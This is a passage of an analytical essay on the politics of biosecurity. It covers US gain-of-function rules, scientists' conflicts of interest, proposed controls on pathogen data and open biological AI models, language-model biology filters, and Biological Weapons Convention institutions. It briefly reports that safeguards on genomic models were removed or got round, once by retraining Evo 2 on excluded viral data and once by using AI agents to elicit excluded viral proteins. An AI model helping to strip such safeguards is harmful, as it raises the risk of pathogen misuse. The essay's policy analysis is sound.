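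- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones;
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or more transmissible, or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
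- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a collapse in farm trade. This second condition matters because virologists routinely change which cells a virus infects when they grow it in a laboratory.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
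| Potential dangerous gain-of-function, which "could potentially" lead to a listed outcome and serious harm | Allowed if a new independent body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function |
| Purely computational work, including the design of new agents | Allowed, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern |
| Life science research in a country of concern | Prohibited |

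Earlier rules applied to a list of pathogens, but these cover any microorganism that can harm a living thing. Universities that receive federal money for life science must check all their research in the field and report any privately funded work that may be dangerous gain-of-function. If a federally funded experiment may have become dangerous gain-of-function, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

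The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended it in the Wall Street Journal, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue and that scientists and funders must answer for what they do. ASM (2026) replied that the policy's definitions were broad, its penalties high, and its distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, called for investment in safer facilities and training instead of a ban.

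ASM represents people the policy restricts, but anyone can check its complaint against the text. Whether a study is banned or needs a review depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome or "could potentially" lead to it. Scientists who want funding for potentially dangerous work must submit a plan for reducing the risk, yet the definitions describe that plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" such work. Agencies have 120 days to issue guidance according to one passage and 180 according to another.

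Lipsitch's reaction is better evidence that the policy is vague, because he has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade and had good reason to welcome it. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive." Gronvall said she thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. The policy's text doesn't establish that intent. It explicitly permits the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and officials can write a vague rule without meaning to discourage research.

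### Were virologists judges in their own cause?

Critics say that virologists spent years deciding whether their own work was safe enough. The New Atlantis argues that the choice was never technical, because the public is asked to bear a risk in return for knowledge. A virologist can estimate the risk but has no special authority to accept it on everyone's behalf. Lipsitch complains that virologists write commentaries telling the public to stay out and calling other scientists unqualified. Goodrum and colleagues do want scientists to make the decisions, but the complaint is a little unfair to them, because they accept oversight by Congress and mention that local community members sit on the committees that approve experiments.

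A 17-member National Academies committee, drawn mostly from biotechnology and the life sciences, recommended in 2004 that researchers largely govern themselves. It identified almost the same dangerous outcomes as the 2026 policy, but wanted scientists to review such experiments rather than have the government stop funding them. When the Obama administration gave universities responsibility for evaluating their own risky projects in 2014, a White House official justified the decision in Medical Xpress (2014) by saying that scientists know their research best.

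Virologists mainly reply that the experiments produce useful knowledge, and this reply has considerable merit. Sutton points out that the mutations in the two bird flu studies were different but affected the same surface protein. When a new H5N1 virus appears, researchers now check that protein and give worrying strains priority for vaccine development. Lipsitch doubts that researchers can learn much about nature from laboratory mutations. He notes that one mutation crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory but later helped the strain spread after it had evolved further. An outsider could hardly follow this argument without help from virologists. Even if virologists settled it, someone would still have to decide how much pandemic risk the knowledge is worth.

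Wain-Hobson thinks money kept virologists quiet. In *Caring, the problem within*, he compares them to small businesses struggling to find customers and says almost none spoke up about the bird flu papers because so many had US colleagues with NIH grants. He welcomed Trump's order and wants other countries to follow.

His dissent shows that someone can know the field well and still reject its majority view. His explanation for the silence is harder to accept, because virologists who agreed with NIH would also have had no reason to protest. NIH's leaders now support the ban, which provides a rough test of that explanation. If virologists mainly said what their funder wanted to hear, their objections should have faded, but ASM publicly attacked the policy the day after its release. A society risks less by objecting than a scientist who is waiting for a grant, so individuals may still be holding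 back. Even so, virologists' attachment to their own research explains the public record better than obedience to NIH does.

Some of the most useful dissent came from people with more to lose. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina worked on the 2015 bat coronavirus study with Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He told congressional investigators that it was irresponsible for Shi to grow such viruses under weaker containment than his own laboratory used, and that this was one reason not to dismiss a laboratory leak. This went against his interests, because it supported a theory that could ruin his field, although it also made his own precautions look good. Imperiale signed the 2023 commentary, but told Undark that scientists should ask whether they need such experiments, and that the answer is usually no.

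The critics have stakes of their own. Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a group that lobbies for strict regulation, so he has an appreciative audience even if other virologists resent him. Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist who co-founded the group, told Undark that he and his colleague Richard Ebright had been consulted on Paul's bill, and he offered names for the review board. Critics who have spent years blaming the pandemic on a laboratory would also be embarrassed to be wrong. However, critics don't always support their own side's proposals. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist who wrote the first draft of the Cambridge Working Group's statement, opposes Paul's bill because he fears political interference in science.

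### What virologists came to expect

Kelle and Dando attribute the change in policy to a change in how people talked about danger. They distinguish "riskification," which treats something as a diffuse, long-term danger that experts can manage, from "threatification," which treats it as an immediate danger that calls for drastic measures. They examined public documents from three episodes. In the debates after the 2001 anthrax letters and over the bird flu papers, scientists and scientifically minded officials kept the discussion to risks and benefits. In 2007, for example, the government's biosecurity advisers said that the default should be the "unfettered progress and communication of science." After Covid-19, members of Congress and then the president took over the discussion. Many of them believed scientists had caused the pandemic, so they were reluctant to let scientists regulate themselves.

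This describes the shift well, but it can't show whether the fear was justified, and Kelle and Dando themselves think there is too little public information to settle where the virus came from. Both study biological weapons and security, a subject that gets more attention when governments treat biology as a threat. They also mention that in 2024 a group of scientists writing in Science called for a halt to work toward mirror bacteria, which could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Wain-Hobson praises the group, but notes that NIH had not discouraged them from speaking and that mirror bacteria have no clear commercial value. Scientists may find it easier to support a ban when they have little to lose from it.

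Until 2024 virologists had reason to think they could accommodate security concerns if they objected early enough. The Biden administration's rules of that year were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Kelle and Dando note that the rules also dropped an earlier principle against creating pathogens unlikely to arise in nature. A year later Trump's order superseded the rules just as they were due to take effect.

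Since then, virologists have seen restrictions spread well beyond experiments like Fouchier's. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers say the ban conflicts with the network's mission, according to SEJ's news digest *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Sutton has stopped planning gain-of-function work. Lakdawala avoids experiments that might bring another call from the FBI, and Felicia Goodrum says that many colleagues are afraid to speak publicly because of harassment. After this, a virologist might distrust a new security warning before looking at the evidence, even with no grant at stake.

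## Life scientists' positions on limits to biological AI models and data

That distrust could carry over to AI, but each restriction would hurt different scientists. Governments could limit the pathogen data that developers use to train models, or stop developers from releasing biological design tools for anyone to download. AI companies already make their language models refuse many questions about dangerous biology, which also blocks ordinary research. The table shows whose work each restriction would interrupt.

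| Restriction | Who would lose most | Who would lose little |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on pathogen data for training | Virologists who produce the data, and modelers who train on it | Protein designers who don't work on viruses |
| Limits on open release of design tools | Academic developers, and laboratories that rely on free software | Companies that already keep their models private |
| Refusals by commercial language models | Virologists, toxicologists and drug developers | Scientists who use only specialized tools |

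Scientists can support one restriction in the hope of avoiding another. A computational biologist might want controls on virologists' data, for example, so that governments don't restrict AI models. A scientist who endorses limits on biology is speaking against their own interest only if the limits would affect their own work.

### The pathogen-data proposal

The case for controlling data is that models do poorly on subjects missing from their training data. Much of the evidence comes from Evo 2, a model that processes DNA roughly as a chatbot processes text. It was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

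Several researchers later restored some of that knowledge by giving Evo 2 extra training on sequences from human viruses. The model became better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*).

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want governments to control a narrow set of new data before AI developers can get it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

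| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Users must also prove who they are |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible, harmful, or resistant to immunity and drugs | Approval for each use |
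| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment," a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their code there and take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, for medical records, but nobody has shown that the approach works for large AI training runs.

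Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as scientists with federal grants. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision.

The deadlines and appeals would spare virologists the open-ended reviews they faced under the gain-of-function rules. Bloomfield and colleagues object that older rules made scientists judge what was "reasonably anticipated," but use the same phrase to define their own data levels. They expect the board to replace it with more objective criteria, such as lists of viral families and data types.

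### Who signed, and what it would cost them

Press coverage overstated the support for the proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, and Iraola Iribarren, in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, described an open letter. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues explain that the researchers had endorsed an earlier, more general statement. Only four of the paper's 12 authors had joined that statement.

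That statement came from a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, 50 years after scientists met there to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. About 300 people attended, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Participants drafted "entreaties," each of which needed at least 30 names before the organizers would publish it, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains. The entreaty on AI covers controls on access to data and models, audits of AI systems and screening of DNA orders. The abstract of *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, posted by Bromberg, acknowledges that many such safeguards don't exist yet or lack adequate evaluation. A scientist could support the entreaty and still reject the five data levels.

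It's also doubtful that controls on viral data would require many signers to give up data of their own. The meeting covered subjects as varied as synthetic cells and engineered soil bacteria, and Michael Imperiale, who helped lead the discussions on AI, appears to be the only virologist among the entreaty's 21 authors.

The people who wrote the detailed proposal have stakes that mostly incline them toward alarm. Several work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies how to prevent epidemics and biological attacks. Five of the nine authors disclosed funding directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks. They state that no funder influenced the research, but a new system of controls would still increase demand for their expertise.

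Some life scientists use the affected data, including those who retrained Evo 2 on human viruses. They would lose little, because the proposal leaves existing data alone and lets approved scientists use new data. Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote both the proposal and the Evo 2 paper, which has many authors. The Evo 2 team had already given up viral data, so it has less to fear from a rule that makes its rivals do the same.

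Imperiale's support is the clearest example of a scientist taking a position against professional interest. Imperiale also co-wrote the Science version, which would restrict other virologists' data and perhaps some from Imperiale's own field. Imperiale has a second professional audience after years of advising the US government on biosecurity, and that audience probably approves. Even so, Imperiale's support is stronger evidence than dozens of signatures from people who don't study viruses.

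### Objections to controlling data

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who praises the Science paper, raises the most concrete objection to the proposal by applying it to early 2020. Scientists shared the new virus's genome on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attached to human cells, producing data that would probably have counted as level 3 or 4. Moderna and BioNTech used such findings to choose their vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

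Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls during a serious outbreak. But a panel would have had to recognize this one in January, when nobody knew how far it would spread. Vaccine makers could have applied for access, though even a short delay would have mattered. Governments could instead keep data on any new human virus open until a panel decides otherwise, but restricting it later would be useless, because nobody can recall data from the internet. Many scientists who rely on open data have an interest in raising this problem, but anyone can check the dates it depends on.

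A more technical doubt is whether the proposal protects the right data. It assumes that models can't learn how well a virus spreads from genetic sequences alone and also need laboratory measurements of what mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if such predictions became reliable. For now the assumption seems reasonable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that general biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations, especially in cases unlike their training data.

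Jaime Yassif, who signed the Asilomar entreaty, argues on the same organization's website that removing existing data from the internet would be futile and could harm public health. Most of the data that future models need doesn't exist yet, so governments can still decide who gets it. This view suits the Nuclear Threat Initiative's program, which has promoted controlled access. Yassif also acknowledges that nobody has settled whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover other biological data. A broader rule would burden many scientists who can now support the idea without being affected themselves.

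### Protein designers and open tools

Protein designers had already tried to regulate themselves in 2024, when they published a pledge to do research only for the benefit of society and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Decoder reported 131 signatories at the time, including Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

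The signers promised restraint in their own field, but keeping the promise required little change, because few scientists think their research harms society and many DNA suppliers already screen orders. A voluntary pledge can also make regulation look unnecessary, although nothing shows that this was the signers' motive.

The makers of Evo 2 and of ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, then left viral data out of training and accepted worse performance on viruses. It is unclear whether the pledge influenced either team. The exclusion didn't last for Evo 2, because the model was free to download. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the pathogen data back and posted the new version online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

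Since then, biosecurity specialists have proposed firmer controls. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a Nuclear Threat Initiative plan from that January that would base access to each design tool on its risk. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes reviewing a model before training if its developers expect it to have dangerous abilities or plan to train it on sensitive data. The paper takes the view that most biological models pose no substantial risk, and it aims to avoid delaying them.

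In 2026 Nature published a feature on whether biological AI tools should stay open. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* summarizes it for the scientists who develop and use the Rosetta protein-design software. The main argument for openness is that a computer design is far from being a working organism. When researchers tested proteins that AI had redesigned to evade DNA screening, simple ones often still worked, but enzymes failed. Designing a working virus is harder still, because many parts have to work together.

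AI is weakening this argument for single proteins. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, estimates that about one in 1,000 proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. At those rates, a laboratory would have needed to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, but only five in 2025. But if ten features of a redesigned virus all had to work, and each had an independent 50 percent chance, only about one design in 1,000 would succeed, and testing a virus takes far more work than testing whether a protein binds.

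Supporters of openness also argue that the same software benefits defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use it to develop antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. They worry that badly designed restrictions would hurt scientists at poorer institutions, who often depend on free software. Both points are reasonable, although defenders have to test and distribute a treatment under safety rules that attackers can ignore.

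Both sides can cite evidence that safeguards are easy to remove. Researchers have used AI agents to get genomic models to produce viral proteins that the developers tried to exclude. Supporters of open tools can conclude that safeguards impose burdens without stopping anyone, while critics can conclude that developers shouldn't release such models at all.

A US National Academies report found too little good data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as transmissibility, according to Rosetta Commons. This shortage is a reason to worry less about today's design tools, but it may also be a reason to protect the missing data before laboratories produce it, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

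Protein designers who argue for openness also have an interest in it, since restrictions could slow their research and leave their software with fewer users. Yet designers with similar stakes disagree about the risk. David Bellamy and Claus Wilke, who have both designed viruses on a computer, are skeptical of it. Jason Kaelber, who also uses AI in bioengineering, accuses them of encouraging complacency.

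Kaelber thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people change existing viruses so that they infect humans or resist drugs, but that it can't invent entirely new viruses. This warning goes against Kaelber's own interest because it could lead to limits on Kaelber's work, but the recommendations don't. Kaelber puts defenses against known viruses first, and doubts that slowing the most advanced models or strengthening their safeguards would do much to prevent biological attacks. Scientists can admit that a danger is real and still favor the remedy that burdens them least, so a professional stake may be easier to detect in their recommendations than in their judgments of the risk.

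Other scientists share Wilke and Bellamy's doubts. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the Japanese version of an article on AI-enabled bioweapons, notes that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards adequate. It is unclear which of these scientists new rules would burden, so this can't show whether those with more to lose are more skeptical.

### Complaints about blocked models

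Users of commercial language models have felt the restrictions most directly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model, with almost all biology questions blocked. A smaller AI system checked each request and sent any that fit its broad definition of risky biology to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that dangerous and beneficial work can look alike. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

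Researchers who complained that the filter was blocking far too much had an obvious interest in doing so, but Anthropic's own tests indicate they were right. The company cut blocked questions by 85 percent by rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, and it found that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses.

The August update mainly helped patients, students and doctors with everyday questions, rather than life scientists. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development." The company now offers life scientists looser filters on some models through a verification program that requires them to show who they are and where they work. This is easier for a scientist at a well-known university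 than for one at a small or unfamiliar institution.

Scientists who complain about filters may still take the danger seriously. A virologist may think that terrorists could misuse Fable and still be angry that it won't help with a vaccine. The complaints even slightly weaken the skeptics' case, because if losing access to a model seriously hampers trained scientists, the model must be useful for advanced biology and may therefore help an attacker too. But scientists already have laboratories and years of training, and the same help might be much less useful to someone without them.

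Pannu (2025) told Congress that some language models now outperform expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Virologists therefore also have the standing of their expertise at stake, as a commentary on the American Society for Virology's website shows. In *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues argue that AI will speed up some analyses but won't replace virologists. They expect that it won't be a substitute for biological judgment "in the next decades," and call for more investment in field surveillance and basic virology.

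Their scientific argument is that AI can only be as good as its data, and that data on viruses is patchy. Rich countries sequence far more samples than poor ones, laboratories test wastewater in different ways, and most viruses remain unknown. This argument is sound and easy to check, and it is also a reason to give virologists more jobs and money. The forecast about judgment is much harder to defend, since Anthropic already finds that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

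The commentary is not an official statement by the society. It accepts that AI could help people turn pathogens into weapons and calls for safeguards, but says little about how large the risk is or which restrictions it would support. It is therefore not evidence that virologists as a group dismiss the danger.

### How far the older disputes carry over

Disputes over gain-of-function research have shaped the rules proposed for AI. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that Pannu and other researchers adapted their list of dangerous abilities for biological models from the list of dangerous experimental outcomes in the government's 2024 research policy. The data levels use similar categories, including transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion. A virologist who found these categories too vague for regulating laboratory work has good reason to distrust them in rules for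 AI.

AI companies' safeguards have also begun to affect gain-of-function work directly, as in the two cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Bettelheim and Owens quote the company's view that it needs information about accounts and institutions to tell whether users are legitimate. A private company is therefore deciding which virologists to help, and those it turns down have no independent body to appeal to. Federal policy has been less of a threat here, because the 2026 research rules do not restrict most purely computational work.

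Some people explicitly connect the two disputes. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) discusses all five of Anthropic's cases alongside the government's slow progress in restricting dangerous gain-of-function research, and describes being "very, very worried." Gounder links the risks, but this is not evidence that virologists who opposed the earlier rules are now skeptical about AI.

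That remains an inference, and the few known cases don't fit it well. Imperiale signed the virologists' 2023 defense of their field and now supports controls on pathogen data. Andrew Pekosz, another signer, lost work to the funding pause and so had reason to resent new restrictions. In 2025 he co-wrote an article that described AI in virology as "transformative but with potential perils." Traverse and colleagues cite it for the view that AI can't replace virologists, so the perils it mentions may have little to do with weapons. A survey comparing the views on AI of everyone who signed the 2023 statement with those of colleagues who didn't would be a much better test.

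## Arms-control institutions and the mandates they work under

The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, unlike the rules virologists mostly argue about, which governments impose on them. The diplomats and researchers who work on the convention have spent decades asking whether states comply. In debates about AI, they might be expected to discount the danger from lone attackers, because their institutions were built around states, and to welcome a new threat, because those institutions are short of money.

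### A treaty for states

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, possessing or transferring biological weapons. It covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production," so a government that used AI to design a pathogen for a weapon would already be breaking it. The convention has 190 member states, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter by Filippa Lentzos of King's College London for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

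The treaty covers individuals only indirectly, by requiring each government to prevent anyone on its territory from making such weapons. Diplomats can press other governments to pass the necessary laws, but the police are responsible for catching a lone attacker.

History explains much of the focus on states. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a large weapons program. Its scientists turned smallpox into a weapon, according to an article on Portside. The Hoover Institution reports that anthrax that escaped from a secret facility in 1979 killed 66 people. The convention gave other states no way to check compliance. In the early 1990s, government experts examined 21 ways to do so and found that none would be enough by itself, according to The Trench, a blog about the treaty. States then negotiated a binding verification system until 2001, when the United States rejected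 it. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts now doubt that true verification is possible, because the equipment that makes a medicine can also make a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no organization of its own. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs hosts its Implementation Support Unit, which started with three staff members after a 2006 conference and gained a fourth after a 2022 conference. The equivalent body for chemical weapons employs about 500 people. Thirty-three experts from developing countries needed funding from donors, including Canada, France and the European Union, to attend a meeting in August 2026.

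That meeting was a session of the Working Group that member states set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including verification, national laws and scientific developments, and it can adopt nothing unless every state agrees. Russia used the same rule to block the agenda of the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, and that meeting ended after a day. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates in August working out whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. By the end of the week they had provisionally agreed on more than 90 percent of their draft report, with five days of negotiation still to come in December. Italy's ambassador warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding."

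The draft would create a scientific advisory body, which could advise governments on how seriously to take claims about AI. Its experts would have to declare conflicts of interest. Delegates could not agree on what should happen to an expert who hid one, or whether the state that nominated the expert would share the blame. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has made such declarations, says that experts take them seriously because an incomplete one could damage their reputation and future funding. That risk may deter experts from hiding conflicts, but the coin-jar experiments showed that an interest can bias an expert even after it is declared.

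### The American offer to verify the treaty with AI

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI ..." The United States had resisted verification for more than two decades, so hardly anyone had expected this. Russia called the idea "brilliant."

Little came of Trump's initiative. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a writer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons and that the White House published no plan. At a UN committee that autumn, US diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, but they submitted no working paper on it to the Working Group in December.

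At a lunchtime event on December 15, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill out the reports they exchange under the treaty, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace an attack to its source and improve the screening of DNA orders. DiNanno also said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures," but did not describe any. When a representative of a nongovernmental organization asked how anyone would establish that such an AI system worked, the officials sidestepped the question. By August 2026 the US delegation was raising questions about the words "legally binding" in the draft text on verification.

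Specialists' reactions to the offer are some evidence of their interests. Many had wanted verification for decades and had good reason to flatter a president who suddenly supported it. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urged them to do roughly that. Fluegel thought they were too preoccupied with the proposal's technical flaws and advised them to appeal to Trump's wish to export American AI, since the convention "cannot afford to be picky about its champions." Supporters of an institution with little money might be expected to give such advice, but Fluegel also wrote that AI would certainly not solve the verification problem.

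Lentzos (2025) was more cautious. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, prepared for the UN committee that October, Lentzos welcomed the attention to verification but warned that AI could "augment, but not replace" declarations, consultations and site visits. Lentzos argued that states should decide what they want verification to achieve before they choose the tools, and cited a study by King's College London and VERTIC, a nonprofit that specializes in verification. The study found that microbial forensics, remote sensing and open-source analysis could all help, but that no single measure could ensure compliance. VERTIC did not oversell these methods, despite its interest in doing so, but a system that needs many methods also leaves plenty of work for verification researchers.

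The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was more enthusiastic, calling the use of advanced technology "an approach NTI has long supported." It cited its own report, which recommends using AI to look for signs of illicit work, and its pilot project to test methods. It also asked governments to give the support unit more resources and to set up a regular review of new science.

### What the institutions propose

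UN officials have described AI as a reason to finish work already under way. On December 7, 2026, as the Working Group began its last scheduled session, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that new technologies were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Guterres said the convention lacks a permanent scientific body, a mechanism for international cooperation and a way to verify compliance. All three were already on the group's agenda. Its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, made a similar case in August, citing new viruses that scientists designed with AI. Meyer said that closing the gap between such abilities and governments' understanding of them was "precisely why our work here matters."

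The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is autonomous and relies on voluntary funding. With the support unit, it briefed diplomats on AI design tools in November 2025 and on the most advanced general models in February 2026. UNIDIR (2026) describes two further meetings that August on technical tools for the convention and the design of the advisory body. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), published on the institute's website, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

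NTI addressed its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* to a wider audience. More than 40 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, David Relman, an Anthropic employee and several Chinese scientists. They warn that AI could help "malicious actors" to make and release dangerous agents, and that designing pathogens worse than natural ones could become feasible within a few years. They call for technical guardrails and new forms of governance. They do not mention the convention or say whether the malicious actors are states, terrorists or individuals, which makes it easier for people who disagree about the likely attacker to sign.

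A later essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) shows how an institution can interpret new evidence through the questions it usually asks. The September 2026 essay, by Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, begins with reports by Anthropic and Google that users had sought dangerous help from their models, but most of it concerns why states want biological weapons. Paxton suggests that China might see its exclusion from American AI as a threat and revise its view of US intentions. This is plausible, but the misuse reports are weak evidence for it.

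| Body | Danger it describes | What it proposes | Related work it already does |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODA's support unit and UNIDIR | Misuse of AI design tools and general models | Briefings and a scientific advisory body | Support for the treaty's meetings and research on disarmament |
| VERTIC | Covert weapons programs | Several verification methods together | Verification research |
| NTI | "Malicious actors," and mistrust between states | AI to detect illicit work, guardrails on AI, a stronger support unit | A detection pilot and plans for controlled access to design tools |

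The remedies closely match existing work, and some predate the current concern about AI. UNIDIR had published on a scientific review mechanism by 2021, and the InterAcademy Partnership (2024) reported on a trial run of such a body that used AI as its test case. AI has thus given supporters a new argument for the proposal. The argument is good because diplomats without scientific advice will struggle to follow a field that changes every few months. But an advisory body would do little directly to stop an amateur, who would be more likely to run into an AI company's filters or a DNA seller's checks. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, goes further and calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality."

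### Lentzos's case for watching states

Lentzos argued for focusing on states well before chatbots entered the debate. In 2017 Bill Gates warned that terrorists could kill 30 million people with a disease such as smallpox. Lentzos (2017) replied in *Ignore Bill Gates* that Gates was directing attention to amateurs, when the real threat came from national militaries and groups with state support.

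The historical part of the argument is that few terrorists have considered biological weapons, and that they tend to use weapons that are easy to get and have worked before. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports this. Before its sarin attack, the cult tried anthrax and botulinum toxin and killed nobody with them. The technical part is that making a weapon takes more than having a pathogen. Lentzos accepted that terrorists might make a viable pathogen, but thought that a sophisticated weapon was beyond them and that the barriers would last into the medium term.

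In Lentzos's account, states have the money and skill to build biological weapons but have held back because of a strong taboo and because the weapons have seemed to have little military use. Lentzos feared that new science could make them more useful by making them easier to aim and harder to trace, which would suit a government that wanted to attack in secret. The article recommends a stronger convention, better investigation of suspected attacks and more openness about biodefense programs, which other states could mistake for preparations to attack.

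Lentzos is a treaty specialist, and these recommendations would make such specialists more important. But the historical record supports much of the argument, regardless of who makes it. Paxton and Yassif, in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, find clear evidence of state bioweapons programs over more than a century, though they add that such programs are very hard to identify. The 2001 anthrax letters support the argument less clearly. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent them, which would make the attacker an individual whose skills and materials came from a government.

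AI weakens the technical part of the argument more than the historical part. If Anthropic is right that its models can meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, the barriers Lentzos described in 2017 are now lower. Terrorists might still prefer bombs. AI could change their minds if they have avoided biology mainly because it is difficult, but probably wouldn't if they want quick and predictable results.

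Lentzos, who has also criticized the influence of foundation money on the field, accepts that access is widening. The SIPRI chapter says that new technologies, including AI, are letting more people do advanced biology, faster and on a larger scale, and it presents the challenge as one of adapting institutions. The historical record and the arms-control mandate probably both contribute to Lentzos's position. The mandate probably has more influence on the choice of remedy, since someone could accept all the history and still want governments to watch terrorists closely.

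Other security specialists draw a different conclusion from the same treaty. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Bold New Bioweapons* argues that the convention dates from a time when states ran relatively centralized laboratories, and that biotechnology has since outgrown it. The institute belongs to the US military's National Defense University, so this view also comes from people with a stake.

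### How well the mandates predict the views

The prediction that state-centered institutions discount lone attackers fits their agendas better than it fits their warnings. The Working Group has focused on trade restrictions, declarations and verification, and discusses individuals mainly in connection with national laws. But Bonnie Jenkins, who held DiNanno's post in the Biden administration, told a reporter that new technologies might "lower the barrier to entry." The article, which Portside carried, quotes her in a passage about terrorist groups. DiNanno wanted DNA screening to stop "nefarious actors." UNIDIR has written that biological disarmament can "no longer be achieved by States alone," though this concerns who should help the treaty rather than who might attack.

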